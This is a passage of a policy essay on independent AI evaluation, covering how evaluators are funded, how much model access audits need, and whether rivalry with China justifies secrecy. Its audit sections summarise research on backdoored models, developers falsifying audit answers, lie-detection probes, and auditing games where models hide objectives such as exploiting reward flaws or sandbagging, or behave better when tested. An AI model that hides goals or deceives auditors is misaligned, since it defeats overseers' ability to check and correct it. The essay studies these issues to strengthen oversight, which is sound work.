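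DeFond's finding may be less reassuring for AI than it looks. Accountants follow detailed standards, face lawsuits from investors and get clear feedback when a client goes bankrupt. AI evaluators have no agreed standards, and a model they wrongly judged safe may cause no harm for years. Because a lenient judgement is less likely to be corrected later, it matters more that the evaluator has no financial reason to make one.

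### Other ways to fund evaluators

**Donations.** METR relies on donors, so a developer cannot punish it by cancelling a fee. But it still needs access from developers, and donors can have interests too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away shares in the company. If some of that money reached evaluators, an organisation that took nothing from Anthropic might still depend on its share price. Donations may also be too small and unreliable to pay for permanent teams at every frontier developer.

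A government can pay evaluators without asking the companies and can give them legal powers, but its evaluators have to withstand political pressure. The US testing centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence. A government that wants its national AI industry to succeed also has its own reason to prefer favourable results. Governments also pay less than AI companies do.

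Developers could pool their fees in a common fund, and an independent body could choose and pay the evaluators. This is closest to what worked in Gujarat, and evaluators would no longer risk losing a contract by writing a harsh report. The US regulator that inspects the auditors of public companies gets most of its budget from compulsory fees on those companies and on brokers. A voluntary pool would be fragile in an industry with so few developers. If five developers contributed equally and one left over a bad report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income.

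A compulsory pool seems the best of the three for routine evaluation, as long as developers do not choose who runs it. Donors could still pay for investigations that a cautious official body might avoid.

### The proposed standards body

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body for the AI industry before Amodei's September essay called on companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. That body might eventually manage such a pool.

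Common standards could specify which records an embedded evaluator must see, how long a company may take to review a draft, and which redactions are legitimate. Evaluators would no longer have to negotiate each term with a company that could choose another evaluator. Companies would also have less reason to fear revealing more than their competitors.

An industry body could also set weak standards and make them look official. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry body for American stockbrokers, writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them. But the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules, brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and brokerage firms do not hold a majority on its board. An AI industry body without similar constraints would let the three companies write the terms for their own evaluators.

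Competition law may also complicate the talks, because it restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. An agreement on what evaluators may see is probably easier to defend than one on how fast companies may develop AI, because it need not restrict what the companies sell.

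## How much limited access weakens an audit

A common standard for evaluators would have to specify how much access an audit needs. Companies have reason to grant as little as they can, because access may expose trade secrets. Researchers long debated how much limited access weakens an audit, mostly without measuring it, but a few teams have now tried to. Their results suggest that the effect depends heavily on what the auditor wants to know.

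### The 2024 case against black-box audits

While lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than reading its source code. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this claim unsubstantiated and argue that an auditor who can only query a system will miss serious problems.

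A model has far too many possible inputs for an auditor to test them all. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave only after one particular sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, such sequences, so an auditor sending a million queries a second would need about 300 years to try them all. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs are worth trying, and a model with a backdoor can pass every test they run.

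With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how to change an input to make a bad output more likely. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on open models, then tried them on the closed ones. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can check whether dangerous abilities return after a little extra training.

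Internal analysis can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to users' political views. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal state whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

The 2024 paper surveyed techniques but did not measure how much worse audits are without them. White-box attacks also had a clearer advantage against image models than against language models, where some black-box attacks were competitive.

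Cen and Alur (2024) argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works for any AI system and is less risky for the company than deeper access. They did not settle when an auditor needs more, and Cen has since helped run experiments on that question.

### Simulated auditors

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, replaced the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task. The probe receives whatever an auditor with a given level of access could see, and produces the audit's answer. The researchers trained probes on examples for which they knew the right answer, then scored them on examples the probes had not seen. They varied three resources:

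- **Model access.** At the lowest level the probe sees only the model's output. The next level adds the scores or probabilities behind the output. Further levels add the activations of the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input.
- **Queries.** This is the number of questions and responses the auditor has to work with.
- **Computing power.** The study measures this by the number of parameters in the probe.

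The researchers ran every combination 64 times, with different data and random starting points, on three tasks.

| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real response to this query? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
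| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 to 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

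The researchers plotted the results as level curves, each joining combinations of resources that produce equally good audits. If the same curve includes both many queries with little access and few queries with deep access, an auditor can replace access with queries within that range. If extra queries never lead to a better curve, they cannot make up for missing access. A company that refuses to reveal a model's internals might still agree to more queries, so it helps to know when those would be an adequate substitute.

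### Fairness gaps and the number of queries

Suppose a bank's model approves 52.5% of applicants from one group and 47.5% from another, a gap of 5 percentage points. Because both rates are near 50%, each yes-or-no decision has a variance of about 0.25. An auditor who tests n people from each group therefore estimates the gap with a standard error of about √(0.25/n + 0.25/n).

With 50 queries per group, the standard error is 0.10. That is twice the gap of 0.05, so the auditor could not tell this model from a fair one. With 5,000 queries per group, the standard error falls to 0.01, and the gap would be clear. Using a hundred times as many queries reduces the error by a factor of ten, even if the auditor knows nothing about how the model works.

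A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. The experiment by Goyal and colleagues fits this reasoning. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries lowered the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes lowered it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but deeper access lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The largest sample was only 100 queries, 50 per group, so the study does not show how much deeper access would help an auditor with thousands of queries.

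Greater access can sometimes reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, even when the model's outputs would be enough. If a language model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time, an auditor who sees only its answers has to ask repeatedly to estimate that rate, while one who sees the model's probabilities can read it directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using these probabilities to make test scores more precise. Doing so removes the randomness in how the model answers each question, but the auditor still needs enough different questions.

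### When the company can change the answers

Extra queries help only if the answers are genuine. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates the fewest answers a company has to falsify to pass a fairness test. That number is the gap between the groups that the company needs to hide, multiplied by the number of queries in the smaller group. In a test of 400 queries split evenly between two groups, a company can hide a gap of 0.01 by changing two answers.

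If a regulator allowed the bank a gap of 2 points, the bank would need to hide the other 3. With 5,000 queries per group, it would have to change 150 of its 10,000 answers (0.03 × 5,000), or 1.5%. If the auditor doubled the queries, the bank would have to change twice as many answers, but the proportion would stay the same, and the auditor would get a more precise estimate of a false gap.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies only on the company's audit interface cannot detect when the company manipulates its answers to bring them within the fairness limit.

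Companies have interfered with outside checks. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the advertisements on its platforms. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then made Meta seem better at controlling scams than it was.

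An auditor can partly defend itself by secretly learning the true answers to some of the queries, for example by putting them to the public product beforehand. By the formula in Godinot and colleagues, an auditor who knew 100 of the bank's 10,000 answers would have about a 78% chance of catching at least one of the 150 changes, provided the bank could not tell which answers the auditor knew. With 20 known answers, the chance falls to about 26%. This defence is weaker for chatbots because they often give different answers to the same question even without manipulation.

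Goyal and colleagues tested whether access to a model's internals helps auditors. Their simulated developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. To make the false answer plausible, it chose a similar input for which the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

A probe given only the model's prediction had an AUROC of about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average across all query numbers and probe sizes, adding the score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is far from reliable. That average includes probes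 trained on only one query per model, and performance improved with more queries, up to about 100.

Cheating was much easier to catch when the developer chose the false input without matching the model's confidence. An auditor then needed only the score behind the prediction to detect it almost perfectly.

The auditor in the experiment did not have the model's weights. With them, an auditor could run each query itself and compare the results with those the developer reported, though it would still need proof that the weights belonged to the model on sale. The experiment also did not cover a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. The developer would then be reporting the model's real response, so there would be no mismatch for the probe to find.

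### Detecting lies in language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used an existing collection of transcripts from the language models Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe's input includes the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives the AUROC for the largest probe, averaged over the four models.

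| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

In this case, access to one hidden layer helps an auditor more than thirty times as many transcripts. Deeper layers add little, so a company could provide most of the benefit while revealing only a small part of the model's internal activity. A probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035.

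The results differed between models in ways the averages don't show. With 3,000 transcripts and a smaller probe, the text alone gave a score of 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Mistral was also the only model on which more transcripts could make up for less access. The largest probe scored 0.88 with 3,000 transcripts and word probabilities, compared with 0.85 with 100 transcripts and a hidden layer. A rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

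The high scores did not carry over to other kinds of lie. The researchers tested the same probes on models that denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, chose a wrong answer to such a question, or misdescribed their own character. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For wrong answers to dangerous questions, the probe for Llama did better with word probabilities (0.57) than with all the hidden layers (0.49). On average, training on more transcripts made the probes with hidden-layer access slightly worse on the new kinds of lie.

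The probes may partly have learned to detect the instruction to deceive, which affects the model's internal state even though it isn't part of their input. A real auditor would be looking for lies that nobody had requested, without a large set of labelled examples to train probes on. The 0.98 is therefore best read as what probes can achieve with one hidden layer under favourable conditions.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

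The probes always had a known target, but auditors of a frontier model often do not know what they are looking for. Researchers have studied this problem with auditing games, in which they train a flaw into a model and ask others to find it.

In a 2025 auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams looked for a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. Those teams could use the model's weights and training data. The team that failed had only API access, according to Goyal and colleagues.

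This is suggestive, but four teams are a very small sample. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the chance of it being the team with the least access would be one in four. The result also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the training data. Black-box access was also insufficient in another 2025 game, in which auditors tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

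*AuditBench* replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that its researchers could repeat the game many times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with its best tool. This was a black-box tool, in which a second AI model wrote many varied passages of text for the audited model to continue. White-box tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. The agent sometimes followed false leads from a tool or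 failed to see what a correct clue meant.

These results suggest that access helps an auditor little if the auditor cannot use it well, but they are weaker evidence that auditors do not need it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and had no access to training data. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in how much access auditors demand, although they released the models so that others can repeat the tests. The best black-box tool also requires an interface that continues raw text, which a company's ordinary chat product does not offer.

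### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with raw chains of thought, a helpful-only version and the ability to turn off filters | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, a description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
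| AL2 | Output probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Detailed methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | All activations and the ability to change how fine-tuning works | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

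They think frontier developers could already reach AL2 in January 2026. They knew then of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model with white-box access. Even AL1 is demanding compared with recent practice, since researchers from METR and Redwood had only six days on site for the Hugging Face inquiry.

Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", while Goyal and colleagues conclude that resources can substitute for one another. Much of this apparent disagreement disappears once the task is specified. Thousands of queries can replace internal access for measuring a fairness gap, which is an average over ordinary outputs, but they are a poor replacement when the auditor is looking for a backdoor, because almost every query would miss it. Charnock and colleagues also accept partial trades, such as giving an evaluator output probabilities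 to compensate for a short testing period.

An audit standard should base the level of access it requires on the question the auditor has to answer. A regulator that demanded white-box access for every fairness audit would provoke a fight over trade secrets for little benefit. Accepting a large number of queries as proof that a frontier model has no hidden objective would be a worse mistake.

### Documents and staff

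None of these experiments measured the value of internal documents or interviews with staff, which an auditor needs to judge a company's conduct.

Casper and colleagues argue that internal documents and data can help auditors in several ways. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Records of a company's methods can reveal shortcuts, and its test results help an auditor focus on what the company has not tested. The developer's code and settings can also save time, since working out how to fine-tune an unfamiliar model may take weeks without them.

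Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to documentation, logs and the length of an audit. Interviews would be harder to simulate with a probe, because their value depends on which questions the auditor asks and how frankly people reply. An auditing game with human teams could test how much interviews help by letting only some teams question the people who trained the model. It would need many more than four teams to give a clear answer.

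## Rivalry with other companies and with China as a reason for secrecy

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. Companies still cite competition. In November 2026, Anthropic gave it as a reason for redacting most of METR's evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

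A company's wish to protect its profits would not persuade many outsiders. The more serious version of the argument is about safety, and has three steps:

1. Information that a developer discloses reaches its rivals.
2. The rivals use the information to catch up.
3. A developer with a smaller lead has less time to test and repair its models before someone else releases an equally dangerous one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, applied this argument to China two months later in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that American companies were guarding their research secrets badly, and that a lead of a year or two would leave far more room for caution than one of a month or two.

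### What helps a rival and what helps an overseer

The argument is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others.

| Information | Value to a rival | Value to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high, since a rival could run the model | High for some audits, which can take place on the company's own machines |
| Training methods and data mix | High | Moderate, mainly to check whether training rewarded concealment |
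| How AI speeds up the company's research | High | High |
| Raw chains of thought | High, since a rival can train a model on them | High, since they may show deception |
| Test scores of an unreleased model | Moderate, since they show how far ahead the company is | High |
| Records of incidents and missed alarms | Low, without the technical details | High |
| Who can stop a release, and how many staff work on safety | Very low | High |

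Competition is a poor reason to withhold the information in the last two rows. For example, learning that executives can overrule a safety committee would not help a rival build a better model.

The difficult cases are documents that would help both a rival and an overseer. Rivalry is a better reason to share these documents under a confidentiality agreement than to withhold them, because an overseer can read them without publishing them.

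Safety methods are an exception, because the public may benefit when a rival copies them. If Google found a reliable way to stop its agents from deceiving people and OpenAI copied it, Google might lose some customers, but OpenAI's models would become safer.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how information affects a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team in the model has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. If µ is large, capability matters much more than skipping precautions.

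The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. With *n* teams, the equilibrium depends on what the teams know:

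- If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose a safety level of µ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risk.
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case, a result above 1 means full safety.

The leader's choice of safety level depends on whether the second team would gain by overtaking it. If the leader chooses safety *s* and has a lead of Δ, the second team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which gives an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If the second team stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. It therefore gains by overtaking whenever *es* is greater than Δ, and the leader can prevent this only by keeping its own safety down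 to Δ/*e*. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster.

This is a precise version of the claim that a smaller lead leaves less room for caution. But halving the enmity would make the leader as careful as doubling its lead.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (µ) | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
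|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Public knowledge of rivals' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge in the first two rows, because teams that discover they are close cut precautions to stay ahead. In the last row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners makes a big difference, public knowledge is safer. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also found in a later model that information can raise or lower the danger, because rivals who learn they are far apart may compete less.

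These results give only limited support for keeping test scores secret, though a developer might cite them for that purpose. Real companies cannot choose the safest condition, because they know a good deal about their own capabilities from constantly testing their AI systems, and they can also test each other's products. They can realistically choose only between partly private and more public information, and in the model the more private option is not always safer.

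The model does not show whether a confidential auditor should have access, because it includes no auditor, and an auditor who tells the other teams nothing does not change what they know. The teams in the model also cannot check each other's precautions. If an auditor could confirm that every team was keeping a promise to be careful, the teams might agree on more safety than the equilibrium allows. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach.

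The model also assumes that each team's capability is fixed, so it leaves out the second step of the competition argument, in which a team improves by learning a rival's methods. The model gives evaluators some reason to be careful about publishing capability scores, but no reason for a company to deny evaluators access.

### Distillation and theft

Even if a developer refuses all outside audits, rivals can still learn from it in several ways. One is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. This requires only access to the developer's product.

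In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier. DeepSeek denied deliberately training its R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, but said its web data might have contained some.

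Only the accusers have the account records, so outsiders cannot easily check these figures. Anthropic has also campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which such accusations help to justify. Even if the figures are accurate, they do not show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

Distillation gives companies a good reason not to publish raw chains of thought, because rivals could train their own models on the reasoning as well as the answers. OpenAI cited competitive advantage when it hid them from users of its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Evaluators can still read them under contract, as METR's staff have.

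Companies' secrets can also be stolen. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted in January 2026, took files while he worked there. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and copied discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach but not the public.

Meta's experience with its LLaMA model shows that giving outsiders access can lead to leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. But Meta had let the researchers download their own copies, which is much riskier than letting an auditor examine a model at the company.

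No comparable leak through a safety evaluator has become public. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because few evaluators have had deep access for long. More access would create more opportunities for leaks, and attackers have already targeted METR. A fair assessment would compare that extra risk with the existing risk from thousands of employees and millions of customers.

### What Chinese developers publish

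Rivals gain from a disclosure only if it contains something new that they can use. Chinese developers that release their models' weights also publish a lot of technical detail. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gave the model's size (671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time (2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips). DeepSeek's later work on R1 explained how the company had trained that model to reason. Moonshot published similar details about its Kimi K2 model in 2025.

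American companies can read all of this, while most of them no longer publish comparable details about their best models. Yet Alibaba and DeepSeek scored in the bottom half of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and DeepSeek got an F for governance in the AI Safety Index. They show that a company can disclose much that would help a rival while disclosing little that would help an overseer.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The Chinese models were still some months behind in December 2026. American secrecy may be part of the reason for the gap, but it has not produced a lead of several years, and Chinese companies have stayed fairly close despite their openness.

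Computing power also limits how quickly Chinese companies can catch up, and a published incident report doesn't give them more of it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips rather than a shortage of money.

### Whether a longer lead buys caution

Even a large lead makes the world safer only if the leading developer uses some of that time to work on safety. Suppose its nearest American rival is one month behind and its nearest Chinese rival is seven months behind. If the leader pauses for two months, the American company will overtake it, no matter how little the Chinese company knows about the leader's work. Keeping secrets from China would therefore help the leader pause only if the other American companies also slowed down.

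Developers sometimes wait, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company could equally use a longer lead to start training its next model sooner. Outsiders would need internal records to tell which it had done. The competition argument therefore depends on a claim about the leader's conduct that outsiders can't check while those records are secret. A confidential audit could check it without helping a rival.

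### Export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A rule issued in January 2025 would have extended the controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

In 2026 the administration used export law against a finished model. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, because officials thought users could get around the safeguards. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit access to its strongest model to government-approved partners. Both companies objected and later released their models widely. In the August *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), lawmakers asked the administration to explain the public process and standards behind such restrictions, including limits on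 access by foreign nationals.

Those limits could affect audits. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. If officials applied such controls to a model's internals, an American evaluator might need a licence before its foreign staff could examine them, and the UK's AISI might need one too. The rules generally exempt published information, so they would mainly affect confidential sharing.

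### The unreleased White House framework

Concern about China and cyberattacks has also led the US government to keep its own oversight secret. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyberattack abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

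The order also called for a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's intellectual property and accept nondisclosure requirements. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn its details. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people in the industry worried other firms would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

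Classifying the tests makes sense, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers would like to know which models did best. These reasons apply much less to the framework's procedures, such as who chooses the trusted partners and what happens when a company disagrees with the government.

In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework, but asked it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. The signers ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

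Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and later sued, as described by Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of them:

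| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of government deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order from May | 7 pages | The privacy of government deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, the law on sharing cybersecurity information, and commercial confidentiality |

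The government said the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Commercial secrecy and national security are thus both grounds for withholding the same records, and a court that rejected one might still accept the other.

The claimed national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it later, or the report may have been wrong.

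Representative Lori Trahan says AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). She is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put such an agency in charge. The agency would still need classified evidence for some tests, but it could more easily publish its rules and overall conclusions.

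### CAISSI and the UK's AI Security Institute

The United States already has a civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models. Gold reports that the centre deleted the announcement within days at the request of the White House, which said it would conflict with the coming executive order. The White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public.

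In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the US AI-testing centre to pause its public reports on models. In November, the centre, now renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research and had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The centre's ties to the White House go beyond the informal reporting that two former officials told the Associated Press about. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

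Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more money and influence, and it would benefit from both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no company or federal agency has a legal duty to act on the centre's results. If CAISI publishes nothing, the public cannot tell whether the White House has interfered with its findings.

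The UK's AISI also works with security agencies and relies on voluntary access, yet it continues to publish. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a UK government paper that uses AISI's former name, argued that only governments can run some national security tests because these require very sensitive knowledge. It also promised publicly accountable evaluations.

How much AISI discloses varies with the subject. In May 2024 it published results for five models, identified by colour codes instead of names. It has since published tests of named models, including one in April 2026 of the cyberattack skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Its Frontier AI Trends Report combines results from many models. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules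 rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Publishing that finding is useful to the public and gives attackers little help.

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that companies, national security partners and other governments also receive AISI's findings. This shows that a government can publish its conclusions and share sensitive details only with a smaller audience. But AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, so it shares some of METR's reasons to avoid a dispute over publication.

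### Antitrust law and safety talks

Rivals could reduce the pressure to cut corners by agreeing on precautions, but competition law restricts what they may agree to. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output, and they might see a joint pause in AI development as one.

Good intentions are not a complete defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

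There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competing companies. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution control to delay introducing equipment that would reduce it. The companies settled without admitting guilt. An agreement between AI companies could similarly protect them from having to compete on safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to show more than that the leaders made similar statements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour does not by itself suggest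 a conspiracy, since competitors often respond to the same conditions in the same way.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Each position is reasonable for some kinds of talks. Companies can probably share the details of a security flaw without a waiver, because their customers benefit and nobody has to slow down. A promise to delay training until every rival is ready is much riskier legally. Talks about unreleased models fall in between, because knowing a competitor's release plans makes it easier to coordinate.

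The government has addressed similar antitrust concerns in cybersecurity. In 2014 its antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, and Congress added an exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The White House now cites the same act as a reason to withhold its AI framework. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would give cautious lawyers less reason to block a safety discussion, but it would not stop private lawsuits.

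An independent evaluator can also help, as when METR studied four companies' internal models without requiring the companies to share secrets with each other. Companies that exchanged that information directly would risk a lawsuit and the loss of their trade secrets.

### What Chinese developers must tell their regulator

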